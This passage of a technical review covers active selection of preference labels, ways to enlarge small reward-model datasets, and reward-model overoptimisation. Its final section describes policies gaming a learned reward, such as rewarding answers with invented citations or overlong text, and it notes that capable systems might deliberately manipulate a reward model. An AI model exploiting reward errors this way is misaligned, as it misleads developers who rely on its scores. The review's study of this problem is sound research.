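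Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that rules like D-optimality still waste labels. If the aim is to predict which answer raters prefer, the learner only needs the sign of each score gap, and a wide range of uncertainty may not matter. An estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, is almost certainly positive. A gap of 0.3, give or take 0.8, could have either sign, although the estimate is more precise. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

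remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated gap|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. In a constructed problem with d separate gaps, one of them tiny (ε) and the rest equal to 1, a rule that only looks at the margin of error needs a number of labels that grows roughly as d/ε². The greedy rule needs roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 gaps and ε at 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

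The proof assumes that the learner already has the right features and that no pair is an exact tie. In practice, close pairs need the most labels to put in order, and getting the order right may matter little if the answers are nearly equal. Close pairs may also take longer to judge, as ties did in the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, so collecting a tenth as many labels could still take more than a tenth of the time.

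Melikidze and colleagues do nearly the opposite and look for pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. Their pipeline collects answers to each prompt from 30 language models and uses an ensemble to give every answer a score and a margin of error. One of their rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest possible gap, measured from the top of one answer's margin to the bottom of the other's. The other, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a plausible score for every answer and picks the best, then draws new scores and picks the worst. An LLM judge then scores both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one with the higher average is labeled as preferred.

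Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to train an ordinary reward model and to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to favour the chosen answers without a separate reward model. The table gives improvements over the starting model, measured as a mean over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

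| Rule | Pair it picks | Answers scored by the judge per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | Probably good against probably bad | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | Best against worst, after scoring all | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
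| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the gap rules beat fine-tuning on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs, which is the basis for the study's claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset built without active selection. The InfoMax rule, which selects pairs purely by uncertainty, did worse than random choice for fine-tuning and no better than the noise threshold for reward models.

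The DeltaQwen rule had the highest fine-tuning score without using any raters. It assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model's answer is better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. Much of the fine-tuning gain apparently comes from training DPO on a good answer paired with a clearly worse one, even when the label is predictable. But DeltaQwen did far worse than random choice at training a reward model, which has to learn what separates answers in general. A developer who wants to learn what raters prefer should therefore give more weight to the reward-model column, where selection gained less. The pipeline also saves labels but not computing, since 30 models must first answer every prompt.

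### Asking while the policy is still learning

In Melikidze and colleagues' study, the reward model that guides selection learns as labels arrive, but the answers come from a fixed set of models and the final policy trains only at the end. A developer can also collect labels online, using answers the policy writes as it trains. With offline collection, raters compare answers from the starting model, and the reward model and policy train afterwards. Offline labels are easy to gather all at once, but as the policy improves, its answers become less like the ones people judged. Online collection keeps the comparisons based on the policy's current answers, but raters and training have to take turns.

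In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Google DeepMind, March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues combined online collection with active selection. They started from Gemma 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters that had already learned to imitate good answers. They had 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects, and collected one label per prompt in batches of 64.

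For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 answers, choosing each token from the five most likely so that the answers vary. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 members of an ensemble predicts which answer in each pair a rater would prefer, and the algorithm selects the pair with the highest variance across members for a rater to compare.

A hundred separate nine-billion-parameter models would need far too many computing resources, so the ensemble's members share one large network. Each member adds two small networks on top of it, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. On answers like those already labelled, the learned network can compensate for the fixed one, so the members agree. On unfamiliar answers, the random differences remain, so the members disagree. Together, the small networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

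In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples of the variance rule, the task is to classify a comment about the water in lettuce and cucumbers as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the reward model would learn from a choice between them which reading the rater accepts. The ranking of pairs changes as labels come in, because a pair's variance falls once the model can predict which response the rater will prefer.

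After each batch of labels, the algorithm updates the shared network and its main score, then the small networks, and then the policy. For an answer Y paired with an alternative Y′, the policy update multiplies the gradient of Y's log-probability by

signal = p(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

Here p is the reward model's prediction, and ε is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7, the signal without ε is +0.2 for the better answer and −0.2 for the worse one. With ε set to 0.02 for illustration, the signals become +0.22 and −0.18.

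Without this small nudge, the win rate of earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches. Saving an earlier version of the policy or training more slowly avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a mediocre answer has to raise the probability of something else, which may be worse, and the nudge shifts probability towards answers the policy already writes.

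The update also includes a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent weights instead of towards the starting model. This limits how fast the policy can change, but not how far it can eventually move. The reward model scores all 16 answers, so the policy can learn from the best and worst of them as well as from the labelled pair. It does the same for another 64 prompts that no rater labelled.

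Asghari and colleagues compared each trained policy with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Their full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Both used the same kinds of labels and prompts and the same model size, so the experiment measured a real reduction of more than tenfold in the labels needed.

Active selection accounts for only part of the improvement. An online version that picked two of the 16 answers at random also did much better than offline training, and picking them by the variance rule improved results further. A periodic version, which retrained everything from scratch after every 25,600 labels, also beat offline training. Online training without a reward model was only somewhat better than offline training. The researchers say earlier work on active selection reported savings of two to five times on a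 narrower range of prompts.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The study's most striking figure is a 1,000-fold saving: one million labels with the new method would match one billion with offline training. Nobody collected a billion labels, or even a million. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^−b

to the results of each method and extended both curves. Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

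The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels is an experimental finding, but the thousandfold gain at a million is a guess about what would happen if two fitted trends continued. It extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment, so a small error in b would change it greatly. The two gains together imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230, given the same tenfold gain at 20,000. If it were 2.5, the gain would be about 3,500. The formula also assumes that both methods can approach a 100% win rate given enough labels, which would be false if either one levelled off below that.

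Even the tenfold result comes from a simulated rater. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model that was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it computed two scores, converted them into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, and drew a choice at random with that probability. They used the same reward model to compute the win rates.

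Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulated rater's judgments are far more complex than anything a 9-billion-parameter model could produce, which makes the results more likely to carry over to people. This addresses the worry that the learner could simply copy the simulator, but the simulator still differs from human raters. It has one stable set of preferences, and its mistakes follow exactly the formula the learner assumes. Unlike people, it doesn't get tired or read one answer more carefully than another. The same reward model is also used to compute the win rate, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people disagreed with it about some kinds of answer, the win rate wouldn't show that.

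Asking people to compare the final policies' answers to the 1,000 test prompts would have checked the last point with little extra work, and would have given enough labels to detect even a 55/45 preference. It would show whether people also prefer the result, though not whether human labels could have trained the policy as efficiently.

### When random choice keeps up

Active selection may not help even when the labels are simulated. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active rule keeps the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then picks the answer pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. The raters were reward models and members of the GPT-5 family. Across harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, the active rule had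 no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selecting and updating took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

The active rule did help in one fragile case. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness against a safety reward model, random selection reduced accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because only some runs collapsed. The active rule left accuracy unchanged. On stronger models the difference was much smaller.

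Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it most of what it needs. Their results may also differ from those of Asghari and colleagues because the rule they tested has no ensemble, so it can't separate uncertainty caused by too few labels from uncertainty caused by an even split among raters. They tested only this rule, so their result doesn't show that choosing comparisons by variance or Fisher information would also have failed.

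*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) comes closer to a test with people. Its method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty with an extended Kalman filter, a technique from navigation and robotics that updates an estimate and its margin of error with every new observation. Tracking every weight in a neural network this way would take too much memory, so the filter tracks 200 numbers that together control all the weights. The tasks involve simulated robots, a robotic hand and mazes, and the rater compares two short clips of behaviour.

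In the main experiment, a program with access to the true score supplied the labels and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. Each method chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, either by information gain or at random. Zhou and Biyik measured how well each method predicted other labels from the same program over the course of learning. Choosing by information gain significantly improved three of the five methods. An ensemble of five reward models improved the most, by 0.12 on their scale, and the other two improved by 0.04 and 0.03. PreferenceEKF improved by only 0.01, which could be chance (p = 0.077), and the dropout method did not improve.

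The methods that predicted best had the least to gain from better questions. When both used random questions, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by about 0.16 (by subtraction), so improving the learner helped more than improving the questions. The rule for choosing questions also mattered. When the methods chose questions by how much sampled models disagreed, which is close to Asghari and colleagues' variance rule, neither PreferenceEKF nor the other leading method did better than with random questions.

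Zhou and Biyik then repeated the comparison using crowd workers' labels for the same tasks. No method predicted these labels well, and none did better with active than with random selection.

Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the labels came from many people with different preferences, while their methods try to find one set of preferences. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of active learning in general, which often assumes each item has a single correct label even though people can reasonably disagree. The explanation fits the result, but Zhou and Biyik didn't test it, for example by following one worker at a time. The crowd experiment also had 5 runs per task instead of 12, and some of the gains with synthetic labels were small enough to disappear in noisier data.

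Selection has a further problem when the reward model can't represent the raters' choices exactly, because the best fit then depends on how the labels are divided among pairs. In Xing's three-item example, the fit wrongly ranked B above A, but it would put A ahead if the A–B pair had one and a half times as many labels as each of the others. Selection could help in this case, but it could as easily hurt in another. Active rules lead to more labels on some kinds of pair than others, while a random sample at least keeps the mixture of pairs that the developer started with. The problem largely disappears with a simulated rater that follows the Bradley-Terry model, because extra labels on one pair then make the scores more precise without pulling them towards a different answer.

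Raters can also make the same mistake. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* looked at a simpler task, sorting texts into categories, and found some texts that every annotator had mislabelled. Nine of the ten annotators put one text about world affairs under business, and the tenth put it under sport.

In that 2026 analysis, methods that asked several people about the same item tended to do better than those that took labels from randomly chosen annotators. However, repeated labels can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes. There is usually no reason for a selection rule built for simulated raters to repeat a question.

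Zhou and Biyik replayed labels that people had already given, and Asghari, Melikidze, Oh and Shen and their colleagues all used models as raters, so none of these experiments shows how people would respond to questions chosen during training. A trial to test this looks practical. In Asghari and colleagues' set-up, 20,000 labels amount to about 312 batches of 64. If 64 people answered at once and each comparison took seven minutes, the slowest figure reported for long answers, the labelling would take about 36 hours, plus training time between batches. Half the raters could receive randomly chosen pairs from the same policy, and each half could be paid for the same number of hours. A separate group could then judge both final policies on prompts that neither selection rule had picked.

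## Stretching a small set of labels with prior knowledge and synthetic pairs

A developer with 1,000 labels and no budget for more can still enlarge or reuse the set. The methods for doing this produce no new evidence about what raters want, so the extra information has to come from the text a language model learned from, an assumption that similar answers deserve similar scores, or the developer's own idea of a good answer. The methods work to the extent that these sources agree with the raters.

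### Starting from a trained model

When labels are scarce, a developer can leave the pretrained language model unchanged and train only a small network that scores the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent answers.

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, trained a small network on the embeddings of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with training the whole model. They used 1,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 1,000 from TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 answers to new prompts, and a stronger reward model, the gold judge, scored the picks. On HH-RLHF, the small network's picks averaged 1.43, against 1.49 when all 8 billion parameters were trained. On TL;DR, the small network's picks scored higher, at 0.78 against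 0.69. With so few labels, training the whole language model brought little or no benefit. The small network's only input is the embeddings, so it would fail if they didn't represent a difference that raters cared about.

A developer can also adapt a general reward model, which has already learned from many people's preferences, to a new task. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned such a model on 1,000 labelled pairs about science and engineering. It was 17.1 percentage points more accurate than a reward model made by training an ordinary language model on the same pairs.

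That gain relied on many more labels than the new ones, because the general model had already learned from about a million labelled pairs. The science pairs also came from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset that Wang and colleagues had used earlier in the same pipeline, so the test doesn't show how well the model adapts to an unfamiliar subject. A general reward model also carries over its earlier raters' tastes. If they liked long answers and the new raters don't, some of the new labels are needed to undo that preference.

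### Reasons before a verdict

A generative reward model reads the prompt and both answers, writes a comparison, and ends with a letter naming the better answer. Preference labels can train it even though they contain no reasons. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several comparisons of the same two answers. They paired comparisons that chose the answer labelled as better with ones that didn't, and used DPO to make the correct comparisons more likely.

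One test prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained model chose the longer answer for its detail. The trained model also noted that the short answer lacked detail, but chose it because the user had asked for two.

The training set was 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4, so this did not test learning from few human labels. On new pairs from the same dataset, the trained model was right 73.9% of the time, about the same as a Bradley-Terry reward model. On the broader RewardBench, it scored 81.9%, compared with 77.8% for the untrained model and 78.9% for one trained to give the verdict without reasons. Training only on comparisons that reached the right verdict hardly changed the model. A model choosing between two answers will often pick the right one despite poor reasoning,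 so a correct verdict alone is weak evidence of good reasoning.

GFRIEND, the method of Zhao and colleagues, applies the same idea to a few thousand labels. It first fine-tunes the language model on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and then processes each labelled pair as follows:

1. The model writes several judgments of the pair without being told the label.
2. Judgments that agree with the label count as accepted, and the rest as rejected.
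3. Each judgment gets a confidence score based on its perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the words it wrote. A threshold divides accepted and rejected judgments into strong and weak ones.
4. Every accepted judgment is paired with every rejected one. Two accepted and three rejected judgments make six training pairs from one label.
5. DPO trains on these pairs, with more weight on those whose levels are further apart.

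The levels are 2, 1, −1 and −2, from strong accept to strong reject, and the weight of a pair is

w = log(1 + e^(α · difference in level))

If α is 1, for example, a strong accept paired with a strong reject has a weight of about 4.0, and a weak accept paired with a weak reject has a weight of about 2.1. Training therefore corrects confident mistakes most strongly. But if the original label is wrong, a correct and confident judgment counts as a strong reject, so training strongly discourages it. All six pairs also depend on one person's choice, so any mistake in that choice is repeated six times. A labeled pair adds nothing to this stage if every judgment agrees with the label or none does.

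Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 pairs from a public preference collection and, separately, on 3,000 pairs built from questions on the medical site iCliniq. The main text doesn't identify who labelled either set, so the number of human judgments behind them is unclear. All the models in this table except GPT-4o are based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Test | Untrained model | Bradley-Terry, 3,000 pairs | GFRIEND, 3,000 pairs | GPT-4o |
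|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 65.0% | 61.2% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.9% | 46.7% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.4% | 44.2% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| Medical pairs | 51.0% | 68.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance on two of the four tests, so it is a weak baseline. The untrained model is a fairer comparison on the three general tests, where GFRIEND improved on it by 6 to 15 points. On the medical pairs, GFRIEND beat the Bradley-Terry model by 15 points and GPT-4o by two, but a two-point lead on 500 test pairs is weak evidence that it is better than GPT-4o.

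The method's parts don't explain the gain very well. In a separate comparison, the full method reached 83.9%. Replacing weighted DPO with standard DPO reduced this to 66.2%, and removing the sampled judgments reduced it to 67.9%, both slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 68.5%. It would be surprising if a weight that varies by a factor of about two added 18 points, so the result needs replication.

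### New pairs from small changes to old ones

LENS, a method from Tao and colleagues, makes new training pairs without writing text. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of small networks that compress and reconstruct data. The encoder maps each answer's embedding to a region of a 16-dimensional space, described by a mean and a spread, and the decoder turns points in that space back into embeddings. Training encourages accurate reconstruction, keeps the regions close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, and pushes preferred and rejected answers moderately far apart.

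LENS makes a new pair by adding a little random noise to the compressed versions of a preferred answer and a rejected one, keeping the most plausible results and decoding them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers rather than readable text. The new pair keeps the original pair's label, and the reward model trains on both the original and synthetic pairs.

The method assumes that a small movement doesn't change which answer is better. Tao and colleagues prove a version of this for the best reward function that their small network could represent. With high probability,

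new score gap ≥ old score gap − c₁ · σ · √d − c₂ · ε

where σ is the amount of noise, d is the number of compressed dimensions, ε is the reconstruction error, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If the last two terms add up to 0.5, a pair with a gap of 2 keeps its order, while one with a gap of 0.3 could be reversed and still carry the old label. Near-ties are therefore the least safe pairs to copy.

The table shows the gold judge's average score before and after each method expanded the 1,000 original pairs eightfold:

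| Method | Where the new labels come from | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | The original pair | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | The original pair | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| New written answers | A separate, well-trained reward model | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
| Self-training on new answers | The reward model's own scores | 1.49 → 1.63 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

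LENS did best on both datasets. It took 0.4 hours on one processor, while the method that writes new answers and labels them with another reward model took 5.2 hours. With a fourfold expansion, noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96. A variance of 0.001 gave 1.63 because the copies were too similar to the originals, and a variance of 1.0 gave 1.51.

Expanding 100 original pairs fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, a useful gain but still far below the 1.43 that 1,000 real labels gave without expansion on what appears to be the same dataset. No people compared the results. The gold judge is a model, as is the GPT-4 judge that preferred answers from a system trained with LENS 61% of the time.

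The extra pairs probably help by making the reward model's scores change more smoothly between the examples it has seen. They can't show which of two features the raters wanted if those features always occur together in the original labels. For example, if every preferred answer in the original set is both longer and more accurate, the noisy copies will mostly be longer and more accurate too, no matter how many are added.

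### Choosing the label before writing the answer

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order of labelling by fixing the preference label before the second answer is written. A language model writes one answer, the program sets whether the next should be better or worse, and the model writes a second answer to match. The instructions list qualities such as coherence, accuracy and coverage, and tell the model to pick a few and improve or worsen the first answer in those respects.

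In one example, a Reddit user's parents had called the American Automobile Association (AAA) after their car broke down, but a police officer made them use another tow truck, which cost $115. The first summary mentions the call to AAA, and the deliberately worse one leaves it out, even though that call is why the family felt cheated. Shen and colleagues explain the lower rate of wrong labels by saying that writing a summary with a known omission is easier than weighing several qualities of two finished summaries.

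Adding RMBoost's synthetic pairs to the training data improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of four reward models and three datasets. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, wrote the synthetic answers. Labels weren't scarce, since the original training sets had about 15,000 to 93,000 pairs. On the two human-labelled datasets, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points. With the smallest Gemini model, for example, accuracy on question answering rose from 63.7% to 68.0%. Adding pairs labelled by an LLM judge instead reduced it to 61.3%, and adding pairs made by asking for one good answer and one bad one raised it only to 64.1%.

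Synthetic pairs can add to what a model learns from raters' choices, but synthetic pairs alone did worse than the original pairs alone in all 12 combinations tested.

Much of the benefit came from the list of qualities. When the researchers replaced it with general words such as "good" and "bad", accuracy on question answering fell back to 63.7%, the same as with no synthetic pairs. A developer who leaves out a quality that raters care about will therefore get few pairs that teach it. Deliberately damaging an answer can also change more than the intended quality. In the question-answering pairs, the preferred answer was usually longer, so a reward model could learn to reward length, and later training would then favor longer answers even when they were no better.

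### When the model or a rule labels the rest

Self-training starts with a reward model fitted to the human labels. The model predicts the winner of many unlabelled pairs, the developer keeps the confident predictions, and a new model trains on these and the original labels. The process can repeat. This works if confident predictions are usually right and the mistakes don't follow a pattern.

Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 human-labelled pairs, the longer answer contains a factual error and the shorter one is correct. Raters choose the correct answer in 40 of these 50. Longer answers win most of the other 950 pairs, so the first reward model learns to favour length and misjudges pairs like the first 50. It then labels a large pool of pairs, and 8,000 of its labels pass the confidence filter. Of these, 800 are wrong, and all 800 favour a longer answer that contains an error.

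If these are the only accepted guesses for this kind of pair, the next training set contains 40 labels for the correct answer and 810 for the wrong one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those labels would give the wrong answer a 95% chance of winning, a score lead of about 3, so the same mistake would pass even a 90% confidence filter in the next round. The 50 human labels alone would have given the correct answer a lead of about 1.4. If the 800 errors had been spread evenly over all kinds of pairs, about 90% of the guesses for each kind would have been right, and the correct answer would still have come out ahead.

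To filter out such errors, Wang and colleagues run each prediction several times and take a majority vote, discard guesses below a confidence threshold, and remove malformed explanations. These steps catch unstable guesses but not a consistent preference for length. A separate model in their pipeline writes an explanation for each predicted label. It doesn't check whether the label is correct, so it can produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong one.

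The full pipeline trains this explaining model on 40,500 human-labelled pairs with written feedback, adds explanations to a million other labelled pairs, and then runs three rounds of self-training on 500,000 unlabelled pairs each. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, against 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled pairs. That 6.5-point gain combines the effects of the explanations and the unlabelled pairs. It is also little evidence of how well self-training works from a small set of labels. With 1,000 human labels, the self-training method that Tao and colleagues tested gained much less than LENS.

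Weak supervision replaces the model's guesses with simple rules. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, wrote rules that favour answers that are longer, are harder to read, repeat more words, sound more positive or contain more numbers. Other rules look for particular phrases or offensive words. A program called Snorkel combines the rules' votes into a label with a confidence value, and the reward model trains on the most confident labels along with the original ones. The table shows F1 scores, a measure similar to accuracy for these choices, on two human-labelled datasets:

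| Dataset | Original labels | F1 before | Best F1 with rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

On HH-RLHF, the combined rules matched the human choice only 53% of the time. For example, on a question about when Nebraska joined the union, they chose "What year?" over the correct answer, "1867". If the rules' mistakes were random, each label they produced would carry about 1/280 as much information about a close pair as a human label. The roughly 130,000 pairs left over in the first row would then be worth fewer than 500 human labels, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help.

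The MT-Bench gain is larger, but it was measured on only 386 test pairs. Hauptvogel and colleagues also tried many amounts of rule-based data and reported the best result on those same pairs, which tends to overstate the gain. The rules did fit MT-Bench better, since choosing the longer answer matched the human choice 70% of the time, compared with 52% on HH-RLHF. A rule can help on one dataset and be nearly useless on another, so a developer needs human labels to check whether it works.

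### When the labels miss a distinction

All of these methods assume that the few labels, or the knowledge added to them, already cover the distinctions that matter to raters. This assumption is most likely to fail in a new domain. Mahan and colleagues trained reward models on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems. Their Bradley-Terry model was right about 94% of the time on new pairs from that dataset, but did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions. The generative model that wrote reasons scored 90.2% on UltraInteract and 87.2% on the RewardBench reasoning questions. On the other RewardBench subjects it scored 75.0%, while the same language model scored 78.0% without reward training.

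The source of the explanations also affected how well training on them generalised. Mahan and colleagues trained a reward model on explanations written by a model that had been shown the correct label. It did well on its own dataset but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues also used explanations written with knowledge of the label, but reported strong results on broad tests. This may be because their training set was much larger, or because their filter selected for explanations specific to each pair.

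Suppose a developer has general chatbot labels and now wants to score medical advice, where doctors care whether an answer says when to seek urgent help. If no labelled pair differs in that respect, LENS cannot copy the difference. Self-training would label medical pairs using whatever the reward model had already learned, perhaps length. RMBoost could create suitable pairs if the developer thought to list urgent warnings among the qualities. A generative reward model might mention the warning because its language model had learned from medical text. But neither method would show how much weight doctors give to a warning when the other answer is clearer or more complete.

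The medical test of GFRIEND shows how much labels from the new domain can matter. The untrained language model was right 51% of the time, and the 83% result came after training on 3,000 medical pairs. A developer with fewer pairs would still need to set some aside for testing. With 200 test pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about six percentage points. That margin is narrow enough to detect a reward model that has fallen to chance, but too wide to choose between two methods that differ by a few points.

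## How training exploits the errors of a learned reward

When a reward model is right on 75% of test pairs, its errors on the other 25% don't simply cancel out, because training doesn't sample them evenly. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of the problem. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 points above average, but half of that lead will be error, even though the errors average zero across all answers. If the error variance were three times as large, as it might be with fewer labels,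 the lead would grow to 3.5 points, but only 0.9 of them would come from quality.

Random error of this kind makes the score too optimistic, but selection still helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

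with both measured from their averages. A higher score then always means a better answer on average.

A few large errors can do much more damage. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one in 1,000, which contains an invented citation. That answer's true quality is −2, but the reward model scores it 5, higher than an ordinary answer is likely to get.

| Answers per prompt | Chance of picking a faulty one | Average score of the pick | Average true quality |
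|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |

A developer watching only the score would see steady improvement. Ordinary test pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either. Only about one random pair in 500 contains a faulty answer, so the reward model would be right 99.8% of the time. Training past the point where a higher learned score still means better outputs is called overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

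### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the rise and fall of true quality with human raters would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a gold judge. It was the six-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT study. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts.
2. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer to which it gave the higher score.
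3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels.
4. A policy was optimised against one of the smaller models, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and the gold judge scored the results.

The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, then levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted a curve to the gold score for each method:

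best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy. Broadly, α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both values depend on the method.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would require an impractical number of answers, about 200 billion per prompt.

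Reinforcement learning does not slow down in this way. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero by d = 7.4, which a training run could reach simply by continuing for too long.

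Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve fits less well at the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could gain more before its gold score fell. The researchers were surprised that a larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

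Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, and training will then push the policy toward overlong answers because they score highly. The researchers had seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when a short one would have been better. They also warn against extrapolating their results to more capable systems that might deliberately manipulate a reward model, since the models they studied were too weak to do so.

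### How many labels the optimisation can bear

Fewer labels lowered the gold score and widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues tested this most closely with a 12-million-parameter reward model, and found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Training on the same labels four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially.

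In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold probably doesn't carry over to current models. They noted that some of their other internal results disagreed with part of the finding, and Tao and colleagues later got useful reward models from 1,000 labels by starting from a much stronger language model.

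*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies the missing link between labels and KL divergence, at least for an idealised case. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM that are both known and suitable. A policy that has moved by a KL divergence of K can also only be so selective. Together these give

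gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 1%, the limit set by the labels is 3.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and 3.9σ for 100,000. The formula also suggests that K should increase by the same amount as log(pM), so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Training beyond that point adds risk without raising the limit, and stopping earlier misses some of the available improvement.

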